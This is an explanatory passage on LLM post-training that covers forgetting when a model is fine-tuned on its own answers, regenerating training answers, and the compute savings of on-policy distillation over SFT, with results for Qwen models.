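Training a model even on its own answers can weaken its ability to follow instructions. When Thinking Machines ran SFT on Qwen3-32B with answers from the same model, this ability declined at every practical learning rate. This is probably because any batch differs slightly from the model's average behavior, so each update changes the model a little and the stored answers gradually stop being typical of it.

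Generating new answers during training reduces this mismatch. Chen and colleagues found that doing so once per pass through the data was enough to cut forgetting substantially, and took less computation than generating them for every update. In *A Model Can Help Itself* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeatedly answered mathematics problems and trained on all its answers, right or wrong. Its combined score on six mathematics tests was 55.0 with newly generated answers and 45.5 with a fixed set. The best score without training was 43.7.

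The two training runs also differed in other settings. In a better-controlled comparison, the model scored 20 points higher on single answers when the new training data came from the updated model instead of the original. But only two of the nine models tested had clear gains in the combined score. A higher mathematics score also doesn't show that a model kept its other skills.

### On-policy distillation

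On-policy distillation, the last step in many 2026 recipes, also trains the student on its own answers, with a teacher model scoring every token. In an example from Thinking Machines, the student had to work out how many whole ice cubes would be left in a frying pan. It treated the problem as arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher gave low scores to the phrases that began this line of reasoning, but not to the wrong final number, which followed predictably from them.

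To measure the savings, the researchers began with SFT of Qwen3-8B's base model on 400,000 prompts with answers from a reasoning model. This brought it to 60% on the 2024 competition problems. They then compared ways of reaching 70%:

| Further training | Score | Student's operations | Teacher's operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, up to 2 million prompts | About 70%, extrapolated | $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ |
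| On-policy distillation, about 77,000 prompts | 70% | $8.2 \times 10^{19}$ | $8.4 \times 10^{19}$ |

Distillation takes about a ninth of the computation that SFT does if the SFT answers already exist, and about a thirtieth if the teacher has to write them first. These ratios apply only to the last ten points. If we include the first 400,000 prompts, the whole route takes about 3.4 times less computation in the first case and 4.4 times less in the second. The SFT figure assumes that scores would have kept rising at the same rate.

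The experiment followed earlier work by the Qwen3 team. Starting from a model that scored 55.0%, the team reached 67.6% with 17,920 GPU-hours of RL and 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation.

The method can also restore lost skills. For the company assistant, Thinking Machines used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher and ordinary chat prompts as the questions. The score for following instructions rose from 79% to 83%, close to the original model's 85%, and the model kept what it had learned about the company. A team that saves its starting model therefore already has a suitable teacher for this.

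On-policy distillation depends on a good teacher and a student that can produce answers worth grading, so some SFT usually comes first. It can reproduce the result of RL with little compute, but someone has to run the RL first to create the teacher. Because most tokens provide almost no signal, a few very low grades can dominate an update and discourage reasonable lines of thought.

A model may not be a good enough teacher for itself, even when the teacher copy has extra information, such as the solution to the problem. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested this method, called self-distillation, on five Qwen3 and OLMo models that write out long reasoning, and found that it made them worse.
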